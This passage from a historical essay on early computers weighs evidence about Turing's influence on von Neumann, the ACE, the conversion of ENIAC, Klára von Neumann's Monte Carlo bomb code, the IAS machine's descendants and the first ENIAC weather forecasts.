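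Haigh and Priestley give more weight to Turing's absence. Von Neumann could explain the universal machine clearly in a lecture, yet he left it out of the First Draft and out of the letters in which he argued for building such computers. He also told his audience that the analogy failed in one respect, since Turing's machine may run for ever and nobody can wait that long for an answer. Haigh believes the First Draft would have been the same without Turing's paper, except perhaps for its neuron notation, which came from McCulloch and Pitts, who had cited Turing. Haigh can't know this, but nobody has identified a feature of EDVAC that von Neumann could have learned only from Turing.

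### Can Bhattacharya's two statements be reconciled?

Logic may have prepared von Neumann for the work without supplying the design. Parts of Bhattacharya's 2022 essay support this reading. He writes that set theory had left von Neumann "mentally prepared", that nobody at the time recognised the universal machine as a prototype of the computer, and that computer scientists adopted Turing's theory as a foundation only in retrospect. The book shares passages with the essay, so it probably presents the same view.

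But "nothing at all" contradicts the earlier claim that von Neumann turned Turing's ideas into a blueprint, which gave Turing some part in the computer. Bhattacharya's position, or at least his wording, had hardened by 2025. Neither version fits the evidence very well. The essay implies that the design owed something to Turing, which nobody has demonstrated, and the thread rules out even the general assurance that Burks described. Anyone defending the thread's claim would also have to explain away a computer that Turing designed himself.

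### The ACE

The National Physical Laboratory, a British government research centre near London, hired Turing in 1945 to design the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE. John Womersley, who recruited him, had read "On Computable Numbers" before the war and had considered building a version of its universal machine with telephone relays. Turing finished his plan by the end of the year. The report was 48 pages long, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*.

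In his own plan for a computer, Turing cited the First Draft and advised readers to use the two reports together. Bhattacharya dates Turing's plan to nine months after the First Draft appeared. That fits the laboratory's minutes, which record Turing presenting the plan on 19 March 1946, but he had written it about three months earlier. Turing borrowed the neuron notation and an adding circuit from von Neumann, so their work wasn't fully separate, although *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* treats the two men as separate sources of the breakthrough of 1945. Turing told a newspaper in 1946 that Americans deserved the credit for the "donkey work".

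Corry doubts that Turing had been planning such a machine since 1936. In 1939 Turing began building an analogue device to calculate values of the Riemann zeta function, which is connected with the distribution of prime numbers. He modelled it on a machine in Liverpool that predicted tides by adding up the movements of pulley wheels, and he showed no sign of regarding it as a substitute for a universal machine. This is good evidence about Turing's intentions before the war, but it has little bearing on 1945. The draft fragment on tapes and memory shows that by then he was thinking about how to give the machine of 1936 a practical form.

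Turing's design differed a good deal from von Neumann's. According to *Alan Turing's Other Universal Machine*, a five-foot delay line held about 1,000 digits, and the machine had to wait half a millisecond on average for the item it needed. If a line holds 32 words and an addition takes as long as three words take to emerge, an instruction stored in the next location has already gone by when the addition ends, and the machine must wait for it to come round again. Turing had each instruction specify the location of its successor, so programmers could place the successor where it would emerge just in time. This made the machine harder to program but about three times faster than other delay-line computers. It also resembles the rule tables of 1936, in which every rule specifies the next state. This feature, which von Neumann's design lacked, may therefore be the clearest sign of the influence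 of Turing's paper on a real computer.

Turing also spread arithmetic and logic over several registers instead of sending everything through one central unit. He used no operation codes, because where an instruction sent a number determined what happened to it. He let programs do arithmetic on whole instructions, which the First Draft prohibited.

Bhattacharya is right to call this a dead end, in the sense that later designers followed von Neumann's simpler plan. The laboratory finished the full-sized ACE only in 1958, four years after Turing's death. By then new computers used magnetic core memory, which can reach any location without waiting, so Turing's ingenious placement of instructions no longer served a purpose.

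But the smaller Pilot ACE, which first ran in May 1950, was five to ten times faster than its contemporaries. English Electric sold a copy of it, the DEUCE, from 1955, and some DEUCEs stayed in service until about 1970. Aircraft companies used them to check their designs for flutter, a dangerous vibration of the wings or tail. Harry Huskey, who had worked with Turing at the laboratory, used the same approach in the Bendix G-15 of 1956. Bendix sold about 400 of them, mostly to American engineers.

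## What did the machines built on this plan compute, and who programmed them?

Von Neumann went looking for faster machines because of the calculations for the implosion bomb. In this design, explosives around a ball of plutonium send a shock wave inwards, which squeezes the metal until a chain reaction starts. Nobody could solve the equations for the shock wave exactly, so the mathematicians at Los Alamos divided the bomb into thin layers and the implosion into short time steps, and calculated what happened to every layer at every step. They fell behind even with IBM punched-card machines.

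In August 1944 von Neumann took an implosion problem to the Harvard Mark I, whose programmers included Richard Bloch and Grace Hopper. The Mark I took about six seconds to do a multiplication, and ENIAC would be nearly 2,000 times faster. Haigh, Priestley and Rope report in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* that the first problem Los Alamos ran on ENIAC was a much simplified model of how a hydrogen bomb might ignite.

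### The conversion of ENIAC

In early 1947 the Princeton computer was still years away, and von Neumann wanted to simulate the chain reaction inside a bomb. That March he sent Robert Richtmyer, a physicist at Los Alamos, a plan of 81 steps, which he thought would use 80 to 90 percent of ENIAC's programming capacity. About a month later he realized that his group could instead wire ENIAC once to carry out a fixed set of coded instructions, and never have to rewire it for a new problem.

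Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"*, use the operators' log book to reconstruct the conversion. The instructions went into ENIAC's function tables, three large banks of knobs that Eckert and Mauchly had provided for tables of constants. Each knob held one decimal digit. Most instructions took two digits, and one line of a table held up to six instructions. The First Draft required programs to change the addresses in their own instructions, but ENIAC's programs could not do this because the machine could read the knobs but not turn them. Instead, a program kept an address in one of ENIAC's electronic stores, did arithmetic on it there, and then read from or jumped to the resulting address.

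Adele Goldstine, a mathematician who was married to Herman and had written the manual for ENIAC, drew up the first detailed plan, with 51 instructions, in July 1947. Jean Bartik, one of ENIAC's original programmers, led a group of five in Philadelphia that revised the plan with Richard Clippinger of the army's ballistics laboratory. She remembered that when they visited Princeton, von Neumann joined them for "maybe half an hour a day".

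The physicist Nicholas Metropolis finished converting ENIAC. On a visit to Aberdeen with von Neumann's wife, Klára, he noticed a newly built device that could decode all hundred two-digit codes, and the two of them expanded the instruction set to use it. Metropolis started setting up the machine on 29 March 1948 and had 79 instructions working by 6 April. Six days later the staff gave the first adequate demonstration of the new system. The conversion made ENIAC slower, with an addition taking 1,200 microseconds instead of 200, but it spared the programmers days of rewiring.

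Copeland and Sommaruga credit Clippinger with the conversion, relying largely on an interview he gave in 1970. But in a 1948 report, Clippinger wrote that von Neumann had suggested the new method and played a "central" part in working out the details. The report is better evidence than the interview, because Clippinger wrote it at the time and against his own later interest. Eckert and Mauchly said they had already planned to control ENIAC from the function tables, and they had provided for this. In their method, however, the tables sent out pulses to start small wired programs, which Haigh and colleagues distinguish from the coded instructions of 1948. Von Neumann probably deserves the credit for the idea, and other people did most of the work.

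### Following a neutron

The bomb simulation used the Monte Carlo method, which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of in 1946 while recovering from an inflammation of the brain. Bhattacharya tells the story in Scientific American's *Lost Women of Science Podcast, Season 2, Episode 4*. Ulam was playing solitaire and tried to calculate his chances of winning, but the cards had too many possible arrangements. He realised that he could estimate the answer by playing many games and counting his wins.

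Neutrons in a bomb posed the same difficulty. Physicists could calculate the chance that one neutron would hit a nucleus in the next instant, but not the combined result of all the possible sequences of collisions. They couldn't learn much by trial and error either, because uranium and plutonium were scarce. The Hiroshima bomb had split only about 1 percent of its 141 pounds of enriched uranium, so bombs could still be made much more efficient.

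Von Neumann represented the bomb as a set of spherical layers, one inside another. To describe a neutron, ENIAC then needed only its distance from the centre, its direction relative to the radius, its speed and the time. One punched card held these numbers, and the program worked roughly like this:

1. Read a neutron's card.
2. Use a random number to choose how far the neutron will travel before it hits a nucleus.
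3. Compare that distance with the distance to the edge of the layer. If the edge is nearer, move the neutron into the next layer and return to step 2, or end its career if it has left the bomb.
4. If the neutron hits a nucleus, use another random number to decide whether it bounces off, is absorbed or splits the nucleus.
5. If it bounces, choose a new direction and speed and return to step 2. Otherwise, punch a card with the result. A split nucleus releases up to four new neutrons, which the program follows in turn.

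The program also stopped following a neutron when it reached a "census time". Richtmyer had suggested these fixed moments because the cards would otherwise show different neutrons at different times.

ENIAC made its own random numbers by von Neumann's middle-square method. It squared a number and took the middle digits of the result as the next number. The square of 1234, for example, is 01522756, so the next number is 5227. The square of 5227 is 27321529, which gives 3215.

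If neutrons in some material collide at an average rate of 0.2 per centimetre, the chance of travelling *x* centimetres without a collision is e^(−0.2*x*). Setting this chance equal to a random number between 0 and 1 gives a distance to the next collision. With 0.5227, *x* = −ln(0.5227)/0.2, or about 3.2 centimetres. If the edge of the layer is 5 centimetres away, the neutron hits a nucleus first. If 70 percent of collisions make the neutron bounce, 10 percent absorb it and 20 percent split the nucleus, the numbers from 0000 to 6999 can stand for a bounce, 7000 to 7999 for absorption and 8000 to 9999 for fission. If the next random number is 3215, the neutron bounces.

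These numbers aren't truly random, and the method can get stuck. For example, the square of 2500 is 06250000, whose middle digits are 2500 again. Von Neumann used numbers of eight or ten digits, which makes early repetition less likely. The great advantage was that ENIAC could calculate a new number much faster than it could read one from a card.

### The runs

The first production run began on 17 April 1948, but ENIAC kept breaking down until Metropolis slowed its clock on 28 April. By 10 May it had simulated seven problems and punched more than 20,000 cards. Each census period had to start with 100 neutrons, so the staff sorted the cards and added or discarded some by hand. According to Metropolis, this run was a test of the technique rather than an attempt to solve a weapons problem. Von Neumann called the method "a 100% success".

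The second run, in October and November, dealt with real bomb designs. Its program had about 840 instructions, no longer needed the hand-sorting between periods, and produced about 100,000 cards in three weeks. The team then found an error in one of the problems and had to rerun that problem. Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, complained that ENIAC was still at an experimental stage for serious work. Los Alamos nevertheless sent a third set of fission problems in 1949.

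In 1950 the team used ENIAC to test whether a fission bomb could ignite the fusion fuel in the "Super", Edward Teller's design for a hydrogen bomb. In *Klára Dán*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay on von Neumann's wife, Bhattacharya writes that the simulations confirmed a fission bomb could not, and that Los Alamos abandoned the design. Teller and Ulam later devised a different method of ignition, which modern hydrogen bombs use.

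### Klára Dán von Neumann

Klára Dán, who married von Neumann in 1938, had been a national figure-skating champion in Hungary at fourteen. She had no formal education in mathematics beyond school. Los Alamos hired her in about June 1947, when she was 35. She found programming "just like a very amusing and rather intricate jigsaw puzzle". Bhattacharya says her husband wanted to see whether someone without mathematical training could program the machine.

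In his essay, Bhattacharya calls her code "the first complex program ever to run on a modern computer". The historians' evidence supports most of this claim. Haigh and colleagues consider the Monte Carlo program of April 1948 the first program in the modern code paradigm, the programming style of the First Draft, to run on any computer. Simpler demonstrations ran earlier, but Bhattacharya's claim covers only complex programs.

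Klára von Neumann's authorship is a little less certain. Haigh and colleagues say that the main responsibility for the diagrams and code "seems to have shifted" to her in the second half of 1947. They haven't found the code for the first run, but the complete listing for the second run fills 28 pages in her handwriting. But John von Neumann drew an early flow diagram that already divided the program into ten parts, Richtmyer contributed the census times, and Metropolis helped to run it. Klára is most fairly described as the principal coder of a program that a small group designed.

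Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, says that Klára von Neumann had no established procedures and had to invent them as she went. But she and her colleagues followed a flow-diagram method that her husband and Herman Goldstine had worked out for the Princeton computer. They soon found parts of it too cumbersome and simplified them, which was a contribution in itself.

The program also contained what may be the first closed subroutine to run on any computer. A closed subroutine is a block of instructions that is stored only once in memory. The main program can jump to it from several places, and it returns to wherever the jump came from. Von Neumann's early diagram repeated the steps for making a random number in four places. By December 1947 the group had put them in one block that the program entered from two places. Historians usually credit David Wheeler, who worked on EDSAC in 1949, with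 inventing the closed subroutine. Bhattacharya is right that the ENIAC program used one earlier, but he wrongly describes it as a type of loop.

Bhattacharya's claim that every program running today descends from Klára's code is much too strong. Haigh and colleagues say the converted ENIAC was not a significant model for the builders of later computers. Other programmers learned the new style mainly from the Princeton reports and the machines that followed EDVAC.

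Besides writing code, she ran the program at Aberdeen, wrote a report on the technique, trained newcomers for the third run and travelled alone to Los Alamos to explain the results to physicists such as Teller and Enrico Fermi. The work was hard on her. She lost 15 pounds during the first run, and her husband was alarmed to find her "catastrophically depressed" during the trip to Los Alamos.

### ENIAC and the Manchester Baby

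Bhattacharya's essay also describes the converted ENIAC as the first stored-program computer, two months ahead of the Manchester Baby. Goldstine's history of 1972 had given 16 September 1948 as the date of the conversion, which put the Baby first, and later writers copied him. The log book shows that he was five months out. The order of events is no longer in doubt, but the two machines stored their programs very differently:

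| | Converted ENIAC | Manchester Baby |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration or program | 12 April 1948 | 21 June 1948 |
| Where the program was | Knobs, which the machine could only read | Cathode-ray tube, which it could also write to |
| Space for the program | About 4,000 decimal digits, shared with constants | 32 words, shared with all data |
| Writable memory | 200 decimal digits | 1,024 binary digits |
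| Different instructions | 79 | 7 |
| Time for an addition | 1.2 milliseconds | 2.9 milliseconds |
| Early work | Chain reactions in bombs | Finding the highest factor of 262,144 |

Copeland and Sommaruga accept that ENIAC stored its program, but only in a minimal sense, because the machine couldn't alter its instructions. In the Baby, the operations that worked on numbers could also be used on instructions. This mattered a great deal later, since a computer that can't write to its program memory can't load a new program for itself or translate one from a more convenient language. In June 1948 it made no practical difference yet, because the Baby's users didn't edit instructions at first and entered programs by hand with switches, much as ENIAC's staff did.

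According to Haigh and colleagues, ENIAC was the only computer doing useful work with programs in the new style until early 1950, when EDSAC began regularly solving users' problems. Even EDSAC had only 512 words of memory, too few for the 840 instructions of the second bomb program. Haigh and colleagues decline to say whether ENIAC was a stored-program computer, because the term has no agreed definition.

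ENIAC was therefore first if a modern computer only has to hold its program in internal memory, which is Bhattacharya's definition. But the design he credits to von Neumann has a single memory for instructions and data, and ENIAC kept its changing data elsewhere, so by that standard the Baby was first. Lewis, writing for Los Alamos, obscures this difference by stating that ENIAC's programs went into the same memory as its working data.

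### The Princeton machine

Von Neumann proposed to build the IAS machine for about $100,000 a year over three years. According to Dyson's *An Artificially Created Universe*, it cost a little less than $1 million, most of it paid by the US government. A dozen engineers in their twenties and thirties designed and built it under Julian Bigelow. Some of the Institute's scholars were appalled. One of them, a specialist in old manuscripts, objected to having even mathematicians in his wing.

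The memory consisted of forty cathode-ray tubes of the type that had worked in the Baby. Each tube stored 1,024 binary digits as charged spots in a grid of 32 rows and 32 columns. Each 40-digit word had one digit on every tube, all in the same position, so the machine could fetch the whole word at once. Switching from one location to another took 24 microseconds. The memory held 5 kilobytes in total, less than a sixth of what von Neumann had planned for EDVAC.

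The machine also added in parallel. A serial computer adds two numbers as people do on paper, one pair of digits after another, so it can use the same small circuit for each pair. The IAS machine had circuits for all 40 pairs and worked on them together. This departed from the First Draft, where von Neumann had wanted to use as little equipment as possible. Delay lines deliver their digits one at a time, so a parallel adder would have had to wait for them, but the cathode-ray tubes delivered all 40 together.

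Bhattacharya, like Copeland and Sommaruga, says the machine began working in 1951, while other accounts give 1952. The dates differ mostly because of what counts as a start, since the machine was calculating in 1951 and the Institute presented it to the public in June 1952. Its users studied more than bombs and the weather. In March 1953 the mathematical biologist Nils Barricelli filled its memory with random numbers, drawn from a shuffled pack of cards, to see whether something like evolution would occur among them.

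By then other groups had completed eight copies. Dyson counts 53 kilobytes of fast random-access memory in the whole world that month, of which the IAS machine and its copies had 37. The count favours von Neumann's machines somewhat, because it leaves out computers with delay lines, such as EDSAC. But Haigh and colleagues say the IAS machine was the template for most of the electronic computers that Americans built in the early 1950s. Some of the about 175 institutions that received the progress reports clearly used them.

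The blogger michalbrennek counts at least fifteen teams that built computers from the Princeton plans, and describes what they did with them:

| Machine | Place and year | Some of its work |
|---|---|---|
| MANIAC | Los Alamos, 1952 | Hydrogen bomb calculations, vibrating strings |
| ORDVAC | Aberdeen, 1952 | Ballistics |
| ILLIAC I | University of Illinois, 1952 | A string quartet, the orbit of Sputnik |
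| JOHNNIAC | RAND Corporation, California, 1954 | Proofs in logic by an early AI program |
| WEIZAC | Weizmann Institute, Israel, 1955 | Ocean tides |
| SILLIAC | University of Sydney, 1956 | Physics, a postal payroll |

Women wrote some of the most important programs for these machines too. On MANIAC, Arianna Rosenbluth programmed a new Monte Carlo method in 1953, and Mary Tsingou wrote the code for the vibrating string. Michalbrennek also credits Klára von Neumann with MANIAC's first programs, but Bhattacharya says she seems to have written no code after 1950.

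None of these computers was an exact copy, because each team had to adapt the plans to the parts it could get. The IBM 701, which Bhattacharya calls practically a carbon copy of the IAS machine, wasn't an exact copy either. It shared the Princeton machine's parallel binary arithmetic, cathode-ray memory and two instructions to a word. But its words had 36 digits instead of 40, and IBM added magnetic tapes and drums, so "close relative" would be more accurate. Lists of descendants sometimes include the Soviet BESM of 1952, which probably doesn't belong there, since its instructions, arithmetic and word length were all different.

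### Forecasting the weather

Before electronic computers, calculating six hours of weather took about six weeks. In 1950 a team from Princeton used the converted ENIAC to make the first computer forecasts. *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* (Charney, Fjørtoft and von Neumann, 1950) presented four of these, each a 24-hour forecast of the flow of air at a pressure of 500 millibars, roughly 5.5 kilometres up.

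Jule Charney, the meteorologist who led the work, had found a way to leave out fast waves that have little effect on the weather. A calculation like this becomes unstable if anything can cross more than about one grid square in one time step. With squares 750 kilometres wide, a wave moving at 300 metres a second would limit each step to about 42 minutes. If nothing moves faster than a wind of 50 metres a second, the limit is about four hours.

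The equation they used is short:

d(ζ + *f*)/d*t* = 0

Here ζ is the vorticity, a measure of how fast the air is spinning relative to the ground, and *f* is the spin the air has because the Earth is turning. The equation means that their sum stays the same as a patch of air moves. At 30 degrees north, *f* is about 7.3 in units of 0.00001 per second. If ζ is 2, the sum is 9.3. When the air reaches 45 degrees north, *f* has risen to 10.3, so ζ must fall to −1, which means the spin changes from anticlockwise to clockwise.

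To forecast the vorticity at a fixed place, ENIAC had to work out what the wind was carrying there:

∂ζ/∂*t* = −*u* ∂(ζ + *f*)/∂*x* − *v* ∂(ζ + *f*)/∂*y*

Here *u* and *v* are the eastward and northward winds. ENIAC calculated the right-hand side at each point from the differences between values at neighbouring points, and used the result to move the vorticity forward by, for example, an hour. It then found the new winds by solving ∇²ψ = ζ, where ψ is a quantity whose contours the wind follows, and repeated the process. The grid had 304 points, arranged 19 by 16.

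A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so ENIAC could only just keep up with the weather. Each forecast used about 25,000 punched cards, and the staff spent most of the time handling them.

Charney and his colleagues judged the accuracy of their forecasts by comparing their maps with the observed weather by eye. In *The ENIAC Forecasts*, Lynch repeated the four forecasts with modern reconstructions of the weather on those days and found that all four had some skill. The equation could move existing spin around but couldn't show how a storm draws energy from differences in temperature. At Princeton, Charney and Norman Phillips later developed models with several layers of air, which could show this. Weather services began using computer forecasts within about five years of the ENIAC experiment.

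### The story that Klára led the forecasts

Several magazines and newspapers have credited Klára von Neumann with this work. The claim seems to have started with a Forbes article in 2017. Smithsonian Magazine then said she had "a major leadership role" and called her the person to thank for the weather app on a smartphone. The claim came from the acknowledgements of the 1950 paper, which thank her for teaching the team how to code for ENIAC and for checking the final program.

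Haigh told Scientific American that this acknowledgement is the only evidence he has found that she played any part. He had read the letters between the meteorologists and the ENIAC staff, and saw no sign that she wrote the program or went to Aberdeen to run it. The paper also thanks the staff of the ballistics laboratory for help with coding and for running the computations. The ENIAC operators were Homé McAllister and Clyde Hauff. At Princeton, a largely unidentified group of women did much of the later computing, and Margaret Smagorinsky, a former Weather Bureau statistician, worked on the forecasts there.

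Bhattacharya came across the story shortly before publishing *The Man from the Future*, and wrote to ask Haigh whether they had missed something. The question suggests that his draft chapter gave Klára no leading part in the weather forecasts. His later essay on her describes the bomb simulations in detail but doesn't mention the forecasts.
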